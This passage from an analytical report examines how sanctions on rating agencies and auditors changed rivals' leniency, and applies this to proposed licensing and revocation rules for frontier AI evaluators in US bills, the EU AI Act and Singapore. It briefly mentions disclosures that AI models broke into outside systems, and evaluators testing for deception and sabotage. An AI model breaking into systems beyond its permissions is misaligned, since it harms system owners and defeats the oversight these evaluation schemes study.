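| Without those that every agency rated AAA | 0.23 | ±0.14 |
| From issuers with a large market share | 0.14 | ±0.07 |
| From issuers with a small market share | 0.03 | ±0.13 |
| In large deals | 0.11 | ±0.04 |
| In small deals | 0.04 | ±0.17 |

The overall gap is small partly because all the agencies nearly always give the safest tranches AAA. Among the riskier tranches, the gap was equivalent to S&P grading almost one in four a notch higher than its rivals did. S&P also seems to have favoured large issuers and large deals, as it would if it wanted revenue, but the estimates for small ones are too imprecise to rule out chance. Its grades on other types of commercial mortgage deal did not rise significantly relative to its rivals', so a general change in S&P's outlook probably doesn't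 explain the gap.

S&P regained part of its business. Relative to Moody's and Fitch, its share of fusion deals was 70 percentage points below its pre-July 2011 level while issuers were avoiding it, and 43 points below that level afterwards. Baghai and Becker consider leniency a plausible cause of the recovery, but they acknowledge that S&P may also have changed its prices or contract terms. They also couldn't test whether the higher grades were wrong, because none of the deals issued between 2011 and 2014 had defaulted by the time of the draft.

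Evaluator shopping may account for some of the gap. Issuers hear each agency's preliminary view before deciding which ones to hire. Suppose S&P would be half a notch more generous than its rivals on half of the deals and half a notch harsher on the rest. If issuers hire it only for the first half, its published grades will be half a notch higher than its rivals', even though its standards are the same on average. The SEC's account of the new criteria makes deliberate leniency a more likely explanation, but issuers that had learned to manage without S&P had little reason to hire it when it was harsher.

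The comparison can't show whether S&P's return made its rivals laxer. The gap was about 0.2 notches in data ending in 2012 and 0.1 in data ending in 2014. Baghai and Becker suggest that S&P was most generous when it first returned, but the gap would also have narrowed if Moody's and Fitch had relaxed their standards to compete. S&P rated only four fusion deals in 2012, so the narrowing may not be real.

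An agency can also have lower standards than its rivals even when their grades match, because two agencies can both rate a bond AAA when one would have accepted a much smaller cushion. S&P switched to a looser calculation in December 2010 and used it on several fusion deals in early 2011, when its grades still matched the other agencies'.

### S&P after its ban

The SEC (2015) announced in January 2015 that S&P would stop rating new fusion deals for a year and pay more than $58 million, plus $19 million to two states. These were the SEC's first enforcement actions against a major rating agency. Before the ban, S&P's clients had already shut it out, and it had returned to the market.

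The ban took little business from S&P, because issuers had already stopped hiring it for these deals in June 2014. GlobalCapital's *The SEC banned who from rating what?* predicted little effect on issuers and investors, who had adapted to S&P's absence. The ban also did not cover bonds backed by loans to a single borrower, according to National Mortgage News' *S&P Agrees to One-Year Ban from Rating Conduit CMBS*. The SEC's *2017 Annual Report on NRSROs* (officially recognised rating agencies) shows that S&P rated 79 per cent of those bonds by value in 2015.

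S&P's second return was slower than its first. It rated five fusion deals in 2016 and four in the first half of 2017, less than half the monthly rate of its 2012 return. Its share by value in the first half of 2017 was 17.2 per cent. S&P attributed the slow pace to its own strictness. Business Recorder's *After ban, S&P returns to CMBS ratings* (2016) reports that S&P had reviewed 13 such deals in 2016 without being hired, and that S&P said its criteria required diverse pools and reasonable borrowing.

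An agency has an interest in explaining lost business this way, and issuers might have avoided S&P simply because of its record. Still, more issuers would probably have hired it if it had again offered the most generous grades. The fine and ban may have raised p, and S&P had less need to win back fusion deals because it had a strong position in single-borrower deals.

S&P behaved less well in another market it was trying to re-enter. In 2017 an issuer hired it to rate a bond backed by large home loans, a type of deal it had not rated for over two years. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the SEC (2022) found that S&P's commercial staff saw the job as very good for the business and, over five days in August, repeatedly tried to pressure the analysts responsible for the rating. The 2015 penalties had not removed the temptation to put clients first, at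 least among the sales staff.

### Warning letters and censures

A warning does not free any clients, but it should raise p if the agency expects a heavier penalty next time. 解, 麻 and 张 (2024), in *Warning Letter of the CSRC on Rating Agencies and Their Responses*, found that agencies that received a warning letter from the CSRC, China's securities regulator, later raised issuers' ratings and gained market share. Perhaps the agencies concluded that they would face nothing worse than a letter, or wanted to replace clients that the warning might drive away.

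The increase was larger where the agency and the issuer had shared interests, which suggests favouritism. It was also larger for issuers with a low risk of default. A generous grade for a safe company is unlikely to end in a missed failure, so it adds little to p. But a safe company is also more likely to have deserved its upgrade. The warned agencies clearly became more generous, but their ratings may not have got worse.

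Deloitte lost business after the PCAOB censured it in December 2007, without any sign that it became more lenient. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015), in *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs*, compared Deloitte with the rest of the Big Four over the three years after the censure. Deloitte had more trouble keeping clients and attracting new ones, and its fees grew more slowly. But they found little or no difference between its audit quality and its rivals' before or after the censure.

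This doesn't rule out reform, since the comparison would miss an improvement that all four firms made because the censure alarmed them. But other evidence suggests that Deloitte was slow to change. The PCAOB gives firms at least a year to fix problems that its inspectors find, and publishes those that remain. Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011) reports that in October 2011 the PCAOB published problems from its 2007 inspection of Deloitte, including repeated failures to support assumptions in audits. The PCAOB had never before published unresolved problems at a Big Four firm.

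The PCAOB censured Ernst & Young in 2012 and Deloitte again in 2013. *Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2019) found little or no change in the quality of either firm's audits around those dates.

### Audit partners who changed before the penalty

Evaluators may reform well before a regulator announces the penalty. Researchers studied 82 Chinese audit partners whom the CSRC sanctioned between 2001 and 2015 and whose investigation start dates they could find. The sanctions came an average of 2.6 years after the investigations began.

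The partners improved when the investigation started. Among clients that kept the same partner, the size of unexplained accruals fell by 0.8 percentage points of assets relative to clients of other partners at the same firm. The share of clients whose accounts the partners qualified, or otherwise declined to approve in full, rose from 12.5 to 26.9 per cent. There was no further significant change after the sanction itself, though that test had only 77 observations. There was also no sign that the partners later relapsed.

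A study that compares audits just before and just after a sanction would therefore include these improved audits in the "before" period and might wrongly conclude that enforcement had no effect.

The improvement applies only to partners who stayed in business. Twenty-five of the 82 had no listed clients after the investigation, and the others' client lists shrank by an average of 29 per cent. Clients that left because their partner had become stricter would also be missing from the comparison. Accruals fell only where they had made profits look better, which is regulators' main concern. The partners may have become more careful about overstated profits without getting better at finding other errors.

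### Repeated misconduct at Chinese rating agencies

After Dagong resumed business in November 2019 under its new state owner, its grades returned almost to their old level. Of the companies that moved to Dagong from another agency in the third quarter of 2020, 13 (40.63 per cent) got a higher rating, according to China Banking News. No other agency gave as many upgrades to companies that switched to it.

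*Punishment on the Rating Agencies* leaves out companies that switched agencies, so these figures help cover what it omits. They don't show what ratings the companies deserved, but they are what one would expect from an agency using leniency to rebuild its business. The smaller rivals also raised their grades further after Dagong's return, perhaps because they had to match its offers.

In December 2020 regulators imposed three-month bans on two of Dagong's competitors:

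- China Chengxin could not rate new bonds in the interbank market because of its work on Yongcheng Coal, which had defaulted with an AAA rating. Caixin's *Yongcheng Coal Default Leaves Ratings Agency Banned From Ratings for Three Months* (2020) reports that the agency had not visited the company, and that it knew about late wages and abnormal debts but did too little to assess and disclose the risks. China Chengxin blamed pandemic lockdowns and the company's refusal to allow interviews.
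- Golden Credit could not take new rating business in the exchange market. Authorities had detained two of its former executives for taking bribes. Both had previously worked at Dagong, according to finews.asia's *Chinese Watchdogs Suspends Top Rating Agency*.

China Chengxin graded more strictly during Dagong's suspension but later failed over Yongcheng Coal, which suggests that fear of a ban did not make it thorough. An agency can lower some grades and still not visit its clients. The Golden Credit case is harder to interpret because the bribery may have begun before regulators suspended Dagong.

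Regulators then penalised Dagong twice more. In June 2021 the central bank's operations office fined it 14.6 million yuan for several lapses, including failing to keep its ratings independent. In July the CSRC's local branch found that it had skipped site visits and interviews, had not properly analysed whether some issuers could pay their debts, and had changed its rating models without good reason. Caixin's *Top China Credit Ratings Agency Sanctioned Twice in One Month* (2021) reports that the CSRC gave Dagong six months to fix these problems and required monthly progress reports. Some of the misconduct may date from before the 2018 suspension, in which case it would not show a relapse.

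### Why some evaluators reform and others don't

A longer ban costs an evaluator more, so it should do more to deter misconduct. But it also leaves the evaluator with more clients to win back, which gives it a stronger reason to be lenient when it returns. Suppose each of a rating agency's clients issues one bond a year, and these bonds are spread evenly over the year. A three-month ban would force a quarter of the clients to try another agency, while a one-year ban would force all of them to. China Chengxin rated 1,381 interbank bonds in the third quarter of 2020, more than any competitor, so even its short ban probably sent a good deal of work to other agencies.

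Dagong's return shows that a change of owners is not enough to reform an evaluator. New owners may want to recover their investment quickly, and an agency may feel protected if its new owner is the state. Replacing managers could help more, but managers can take their habits to a competitor. The audit-partner study found no significant change among other partners at the same firms, so penalties may work better when they also apply to the individuals responsible. Under Chinese rules, an audit partner who offends repeatedly can be banned for ten years or more, and the ban still applies if the partner moves to another firm.

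Good behaviour during a ban is weak evidence of reform. Dagong lowered its ratings while it was barred from rating new bonds, but leniency could win it little business then. The incentive to be lenient returned when the ban ended, which is when close supervision would have mattered most. The CSRC ordered monthly reports 20 months after Dagong resumed business.

Losing clients doesn't always make an evaluator lenient. The Chinese audit partners became stricter even after losing many clients, probably because an investigation was under way and a worse penalty might follow. When S&P set out to regain its fusion business in 2012, the SEC had never brought an enforcement action against a major rating agency. The official who wrote the Great Depression article worried that he might have to answer to the SEC or the Justice Department, but S&P published the article anyway.

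## How accreditation of AI evaluators would be granted and withdrawn

Organisations that test the most advanced AI systems don't yet need accreditation, so regulators have none to revoke. American lawmakers have proposed licences for them, and the European Union and Singapore have schemes for evaluators of other kinds of AI. The details of these schemes determine what an evaluator would lose along with its accreditation (V) and how much leniency would raise the chance of losing it (p).

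### Who evaluates AI systems now

AI developers do much of their own safety testing. Small organisations do most of the outside testing. For example, METR measures what AI models can do without human help, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and Transluce builds tools for examining models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes such groups as surviving on whatever access to the models they can negotiate.

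Governments also test some models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme to expand this scrutiny, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the AI auditing market as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer does, by sending it requests and reading the answers. A few also saw material such as the model's written reasoning or the developer's internal documents. Developers decided who got this access, usually under confidential contracts, and could influence what evaluators tested, when they tested it and what they published. Some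 developers also funded their evaluators.

Access to a developer's models works rather like a licence that the developer issues. Suppose future access is worth 100 to an evaluator, and a critical report raises the chance of losing it by 5 percentage points. The expected loss from such a report is then 5. A regulator's threat to revoke a licence is meant to discourage leniency, but a developer's control of access gives evaluators a reason to be lenient, even if they take no fee. Brundage and colleagues call this a potential conflict of interest, but that is not evidence that evaluators have softened their reports.

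Most evaluations cover one model at one moment, and developers often update a model without letting outsiders retest it. Few evaluators look at how a company manages risk or whether its safeguards work across its products.

### What a thorough audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding kind of evaluation called frontier AI auditing. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. An auditor would use secure access to non-public information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

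One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor takes on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the proposal lists METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. The proposal recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

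A regulator that revokes accreditation to punish leniency has to separate careless evaluations from those where better work might not have caught the problem. Suppose a developer hides a dangerous test result from an evaluator working at level 2. The evaluator issues a favourable report, and the model later causes a disaster. The evaluator missed the danger, but better work at level 2 might not have revealed it.

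The paper recommends a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This body could revoke accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for accreditation. They know the market well, but their organisations could benefit from a scheme that kept out newer competitors.

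### Which rules are in force

Of the schemes compared here, only the European Union's AI Act is law in force. Its rules for notified bodies, the firms that certify AI systems, have applied since August 2025. National authorities designate these firms, which assess certain high-risk systems, including some that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Developers themselves assess most other high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and doesn't require a notified body to certify them.

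Singapore's scheme is also aimed at AI applications. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, announced an AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and planned to launch it in the third quarter. Accredited firms would test AI systems in fields such as health care and finance. The foundation offers them recognition and a chance to meet customers, but the announcement doesn't mention any requirement to hire an accredited tester. A firm that lost its accreditation could presumably keep working, so V would be much lower than for a rating agency whose grades have legal effect.

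The United States has no accreditation scheme for AI evaluators, only bills and promises. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have had CAISI's director license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* adds that these organisations would have audited large developers at least twice a year. The draft would also have raised CAISI's budget to $100 million a year, according to the Cato Institute.

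The sponsors split up the 269-page draft partly because it would have had to pass through as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In July they introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license evaluators, and fewer developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator than under the draft.

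The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed evaluator only for developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The June draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A company earning $600 million a year would have needed a licensed evaluator under the draft, but it wouldn't under the bill because its three-year revenue would be $1.8 billion. If it had spent at least $1 billion on AI, it would still need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, but the auditor wouldn't need a licence.

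The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. By 1 December Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By then her party had won majorities in both houses of the next Congress. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, so any licensing law will probably differ from the July text.

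State lawmakers have proposed their own schemes. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would require large developers to hire a verifier every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Until the end of 2028, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From January 2029, the verifier would need accreditation from a state office. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would override such a law because it bars states from imposing this kind of audit requirement on developers. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

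The April 2025 version of the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2025) is weaker. From January 2027, it would require anyone conducting an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency first, but it wouldn't itself require developers to get an audit. In 2025, an early version of another California bill, SB 813, went further. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and the certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court. That benefit could increase what developers will pay for a favourable judgment, as India's bank rules do for a high credit rating.

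### Auditors that nobody approves

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business have promised to hire outside auditors without waiting for a law. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a series of disclosures that AI models had broken into outside systems. An external auditor or evaluator is to check whether each company's internal controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

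CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

The accord doesn't require anyone outside a company to approve its auditor, and it gives the government no way to disqualify an auditor that is too lenient. A company could replace an auditor it found too strict. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, so the auditors may end up applying standards that their clients wrote. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it adds no legal requirements.

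### What an evaluator would have to show

The licensing conditions in the FRONTIER Act mostly concern methods and independence. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would prescribe corrections, how its methods would keep up with the technology, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

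The New York bill sets broader conditions. It would require expertise in corporate compliance and AI safety and an ability to deal with conflicts of interest, with the details left to regulations. The state could also stop a verifier's employees from taking jobs with developers for a time after they leave. California's AB 1405 would require little more than a fee, contact details, a description of the auditor's procedures and any qualifications the auditor wishes to list. It has no provision for rejecting applicants, although it would bar auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit.

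All three bills let the developer choose its evaluator. A licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act would therefore have to show independence from an industry whose largest companies are its only possible clients for this work. The bill would require evaluators to report their funding sources and would leave the rules on conflicts of interest to the under secretary. For the unlicensed annual audits, it would forbid payment that depends on the result, as the New York bill would for its verifiers. Such a ban would prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer could still hire a different auditor or verifier the next year.

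The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to give its licensed evaluator prompt access to unedited records, staff and systems, and the developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing. The developer could impose reasonable security restrictions, but the evaluator would have to describe any serious limits in its report. The evaluator would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time. These rules would take away much of a developer's power to punish a strict evaluator by withholding information, though the developer could still choose a more lenient one.

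The standard that licensed evaluators would apply leaves a lot of room for disagreement. A developer meets it if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $5 billion. One evaluator sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will cause $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion, and finds the risk acceptable. Another puts the chance at 1 in 100, an expected loss of $10 billion, and finds the risk unacceptable.

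Two evaluators could honestly disagree, because nobody has reliable data on disasters that haven't happened. If such disagreement makes it worthwhile to shop for a favorable evaluator, as it does in models of credit ratings, shopping could be a serious problem even when evaluators are careful.

A favourable report wouldn't be worth as much as a high credit rating. A developer covered by the bill would need an evaluator's report, but could release a model without the evaluator's approval. In this respect, licensed evaluators would be more like audit firms, whose clients have to publish even a critical audit opinion.

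### How an evaluator could lose its accreditation

The table compares the rules for withdrawing accreditation. The entries for Singapore refer to the May 2026 announcement.

| Scheme | Who could withdraw it | Grounds | Evaluator's right to object | Earlier judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authority, or the European Commission if that authority fails to act | Evaluator no longer meets the requirements or neglects its duties | Right to respond before the decision | Detailed rules |
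| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary of commerce | Six grounds, all mandatory | None specified | No rule |
| New York A. 11636 | State office | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | No rule |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody named | None | None | No rule |
| Singapore's programme | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

AB 1405 would let the public report an auditor's misconduct, and would require the agency to keep those reports until ten years after the auditor's enrolment ends. But it doesn't explain how enrolment could end.

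The FRONTIER Act has the most specific grounds. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The evaluator's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The evaluator departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change in its circumstances compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail to meet the standard for catastrophic risk.
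- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to comply with its obligations under the bill.

The fourth ground has an exception for an evaluator that reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, if the failure occurred because the developer refused to make them. The exception does not cover an evaluator that worked carefully but missed the problem. Evaluators might therefore find it safest to report every conceivable weakness, which would lead to more false alarms.

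An evaluator could also lose its licence under the fifth ground without doing anything wrong. Rivals using the same methods would learn that they had to update those methods, but would learn nothing about how the government treats leniency.

The sixth ground could apply to very minor faults, because it doesn't require the breach to be serious. Evaluators must submit some reports within seven days, so an evaluator could in theory lose its licence over a single late report. In practice the under secretary would probably avoid making a formal finding over something so small. The regulations could also set out when an evaluator has to correct its mistakes, but the bill itself doesn't provide for fining evaluators or temporarily suspending their licences. Unlike SEBI in the Brickwork case, the American regulator would have few lighter penalties available.

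An evaluator whose licence was fully revoked would still have some work. It wouldn't need a licence to carry out the annual audits of whether a developer follows its own framework, which the largest developers need in addition to the licensed assessments. Unless the regulations prevented it, the evaluator could go on auditing the same developer.

In the EU, a national authority that doubts a notified body must investigate, tell the firm its objections and hear its reply. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the firm's designation, depending on how serious the failings are. The European Commission can also investigate. If it finds that a firm doesn't meet the requirements and the member state takes no action, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself, so a national government can't fully protect an evaluator it favors.

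The FRONTIER Act provides an appeal for developers but not for evaluators. If the government orders a developer to stop using a model because of imminent danger, the developer can request a hearing, with a decision due within 30 days, and can challenge a final order in federal court. An evaluator that lost its licence could probably sue under general American administrative law, which also usually entitles licence holders to a warning and a chance to correct their faults before revocation. The bill would let expert panels advise on granting and revoking licences, which might make arbitrary decisions less likely, but the under secretary would decide.

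### What would happen to earlier judgments

When a European notified body loses its designation, the national authority must make it withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. Its other certificates can stay valid for nine months if regulators in the developer's country confirm that the AI system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the system. The regulators can extend this period by three months at a time, within limits.

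AI developers would have nine months to switch evaluators, longer than the clients of a deregistered European rating agency get, so they might be less tempted to take the first evaluator that offered a quick approval. But the new evaluator has to accept responsibility for a system its predecessor certified, and may want to examine it closely before agreeing.

The FRONTIER Act has no rule about the earlier reports of an evaluator that loses its licence, and no deadline for the developer to replace it. Developers wouldn't need approval to release their models, so the models could stay in use. The bigger problem may be that nobody would be monitoring them. A licensed evaluator must warn the government within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. After a revocation, no outside evaluator would clearly have that duty until the developer hired another one.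 Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so even a short gap could matter. They suggest that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

If a model causes a catastrophe, the bill bars lawsuits against its evaluator for the resulting losses, provided the evaluator had a licence when it assessed the model. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An evaluator that lost its licence would keep this protection for earlier assessments.

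This immunity makes a licence more valuable, because few firms would want to judge such risks without it. But it also removes another reason to be careful, since licensed evaluators would have much less to fear from the courts than the audit firms that took on Arthur Andersen's clients. The bill would therefore rely heavily on the threat of revocation to deter leniency.

### Whether evaluators should need a licence

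In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify themselves and that the department would have no power to set standards for them.

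Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Suppose one evaluator charges $5 million and spends three months inside the company, while another charges $1 million and takes two weeks. If both audits satisfy the law, a developer in a hurry has good reason to choose the second.

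Licensing wouldn't necessarily stop evaluators from competing on leniency. The Chinese agencies that inflated their ratings were all accredited, and they still competed this way. But licensing can set a minimum standard, which might exclude a two-week audit.

Fathom, a non-profit that developed the independent verification model, supports licensing for a different reason. It argues that any testing method written into law would soon be out of date, while competing evaluators could keep improving theirs. The government could revoke a licence when an evaluator's work "does not hold up in the field" (Fathom, 2026). The Washington Examiner article adds that a licensed industry would attract money and talent to a science that hardly exists yet.

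The undeveloped science of AI testing makes licensing harder. If nobody knows which tests can show that a model is safe, the under secretary has little basis for deciding whether an applicant's plan is adequate. The government might approve the methods that established evaluators use and reject better ones that it doesn't understand. Licensing could then keep out new evaluators, as official recognition kept out new rating agencies in the United States. The market for AI evaluators is already small. The FRONTIER Act would at least require Congress's audit office to report each year on how many evaluators are licensed and what is keeping others out.

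A government could also misuse the power to license. In comments quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock called Anthropic's bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act but fairly reasonable. He said that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit the executive branch's rulemaking power, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse it. A hostile official could harm a developer indirectly by revoking its evaluator's licence, which would leave the developer unable to meet its legal duties until it found another evaluator. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and his co-authors propose would make politicians less directly involved in these decisions, though the government would still approve its standards.

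After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it would soon propose requirements for evaluators and was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping. In his reply, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also described an important role for states in setting evaluators' standards. That would make it harder for one hostile official to shut an evaluator out of the whole market. But an evaluator might then lose its accreditation in New York and keep it in California, so its rivals would have less to fear from any one regulator.

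## What a revocation would do among AI evaluators, and which rules would change it

No regulator has yet banned an AI evaluator, so any account of how rivals would react to a ban is an inference from finance and auditing. A hypothetical market illustrates what that inference depends on.

### Five evaluators and six developers

Suppose six developers must each hire one of five accredited evaluators. The numbers are based on *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which reports that six companies signed the White House accord and that Connecticut has passed a pilot scheme that lets it approve up to five evaluators. One evaluator has two clients, and the other four have one each. The regulator then sanctions the evaluator with two clients.

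For example, two of its rivals might be a specialist and a consultancy, each making a profit of $4 million a year, of which $1 million comes from its developer. Without accreditation, the specialist would lose all $4 million, because its other customers also insist on an accredited evaluator. The consultancy would lose only the $1 million from its developer, because its other customers don't care about accreditation. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, V is $40 million for the specialist and $10 million for the consultancy.

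In an ordinary year, each rival gains 0.5 from leniency (g), and both think it adds 2 percentage points to their chance of losing accreditation (p). A rival is strict when its expected loss from leniency, pV, is greater than g. The specialist's expected loss is 0.8, so it is strict, while the consultancy's is 0.2, so it is lenient. The sanction raises both rivals' estimates of p to 10 percentage points.

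A revocation may also raise g. A developer's contract is worth 10, and each of the four rivals has a 25 per cent chance of winning a freed client if all are equally strict. If leniency raises one rival's chance to 55 per cent, that rival gains an expected 3 per freed client.

| Freed clients | Gain from leniency (g) | Specialist (pV = 4) | Consultancy (pV = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Stays strict | Becomes strict |
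| 1 | 3.5 | Stays strict | Stays lenient |
| 2 | 6.5 | Becomes lenient | Stays lenient |

The market gets stricter if the sanction leaves no clients looking for a new evaluator and laxer if it leaves two, even though rivals fear the sanction equally in both cases. Two clients are a third of this market, whereas Brickwork had about 11 per cent of Indian ratings and Dagong about 15 per cent of its market. Because there are so few large AI developers, banning one evaluator could release an unusually large share of the business to its rivals.

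The consultancy's licence might be worth more than the accredited income it brings in, because a ban could also drive away its other customers, as Arthur Andersen's indictment did. In that case, the consultancy would have almost as much to lose as the specialist.

The table assumes that the rivals have enough staff to take on the freed clients. If they don't, being lenient can't win them any of those clients, g stays at 0.5, and both rivals are strict. But a shortage of evaluators could also make them too harsh. Suppose the specialist has a one-in-two chance of losing its accreditation if it approves a model that later fails, so its expected loss from a missed failure is 20. If other evaluators have room for new clients, a developer that gets an unfavourable report has a one-in-five chance of leaving, so the expected loss from a false alarm is 2. The specialist then minimises its expected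 loss by reporting unfavourably whenever the chance of failure is above 2 / (2 + 20), or about 9 per cent. If no other evaluator has room, the chance that the developer leaves might be one in a hundred. The expected loss from a false alarm is then 0.1, and the cut-off drops to about 0.5 per cent.

Whether that is too harsh depends on how much harm the model could do. If a failure would do 19 times as much harm as the model does good, the right cut-off is 5 per cent, and the specialist is too lenient when its rivals have room and too harsh when they don't. If it would do 200 times as much, the right cut-off is about 0.5 per cent, and the frightened evaluator gets it right.

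A shortage of evaluators now looks more likely than a surplus. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* warns against assuming that there will be enough auditors for the audits that policies call for. A ban in the first years of a licensing scheme would therefore probably cause more delay and caution than competition for clients. But the shortage could ease quickly if the banned evaluator's staff joined its rivals, as many of Andersen's did, since they would add capacity and bring contacts with their former clients.

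### How AI evaluation differs from finance

AI evaluators have nothing like the default records that regulators use to judge rating agencies. If the six developers each need two reports a year, the market produces 12. If 1 per cent of favourable reports preceded a serious failure, there would be about one failure every eight years, and it could take decades to tell whether a ban had made the remaining evaluators better.

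Rare failures also weaken the threat of revocation. Suppose leniency raises the chance that a failure follows a report from 1 to 3 per cent. With two reports a year, that adds about 4 percentage points to an evaluator's yearly chance of a missed failure. If investigators can trace only a quarter of failures to a bad evaluation, p is 1 per cent. The specialist would then be lenient even if no clients were freed, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. The 10 per cent in the example is realistic only if the regulator checks evaluators' work directly instead of waiting for failures.

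Tracing a failure to an evaluation is hard because the AI system keeps changing. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a financial auditor, by contrast, examines a fixed set of books at a defined time. Kalkar et al. recommend that a finding apply only to the version and uses that the evaluator examined. This limit is sensible, but it gives a careless evaluator a defence, since the model that failed will often differ from the one it assessed. Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, and small differences in how they run a test can change the result. Rivals could therefore attribute a revocation to bad luck or a dispute over methods, and see no reason to become stricter.

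Large AI developers also have more power over their evaluators than most borrowers have over a rating agency. Brundage and his co-authors note that auditing rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An evaluator that earned all its fees from the six developers, in equal shares, would get about 17 per cent from each.

Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but that tensions over publishing the findings soon followed. Evaluators who work inside a company might be harder to replace, so a developer would have less opportunity to switch to a lenient one, but the evaluators would also have more to lose by annoying the developer.

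The condition pV > g also fits nonprofits and public bodies less well, because they don't mainly work for profit. A nonprofit funded by grants gains little from extra fees and might turn away the revoked evaluator's clients, leaving them to more commercial rivals. But it still needs access to models, which gives developers some power over it. A government institute may worry more about its ministers than about losing a licence.

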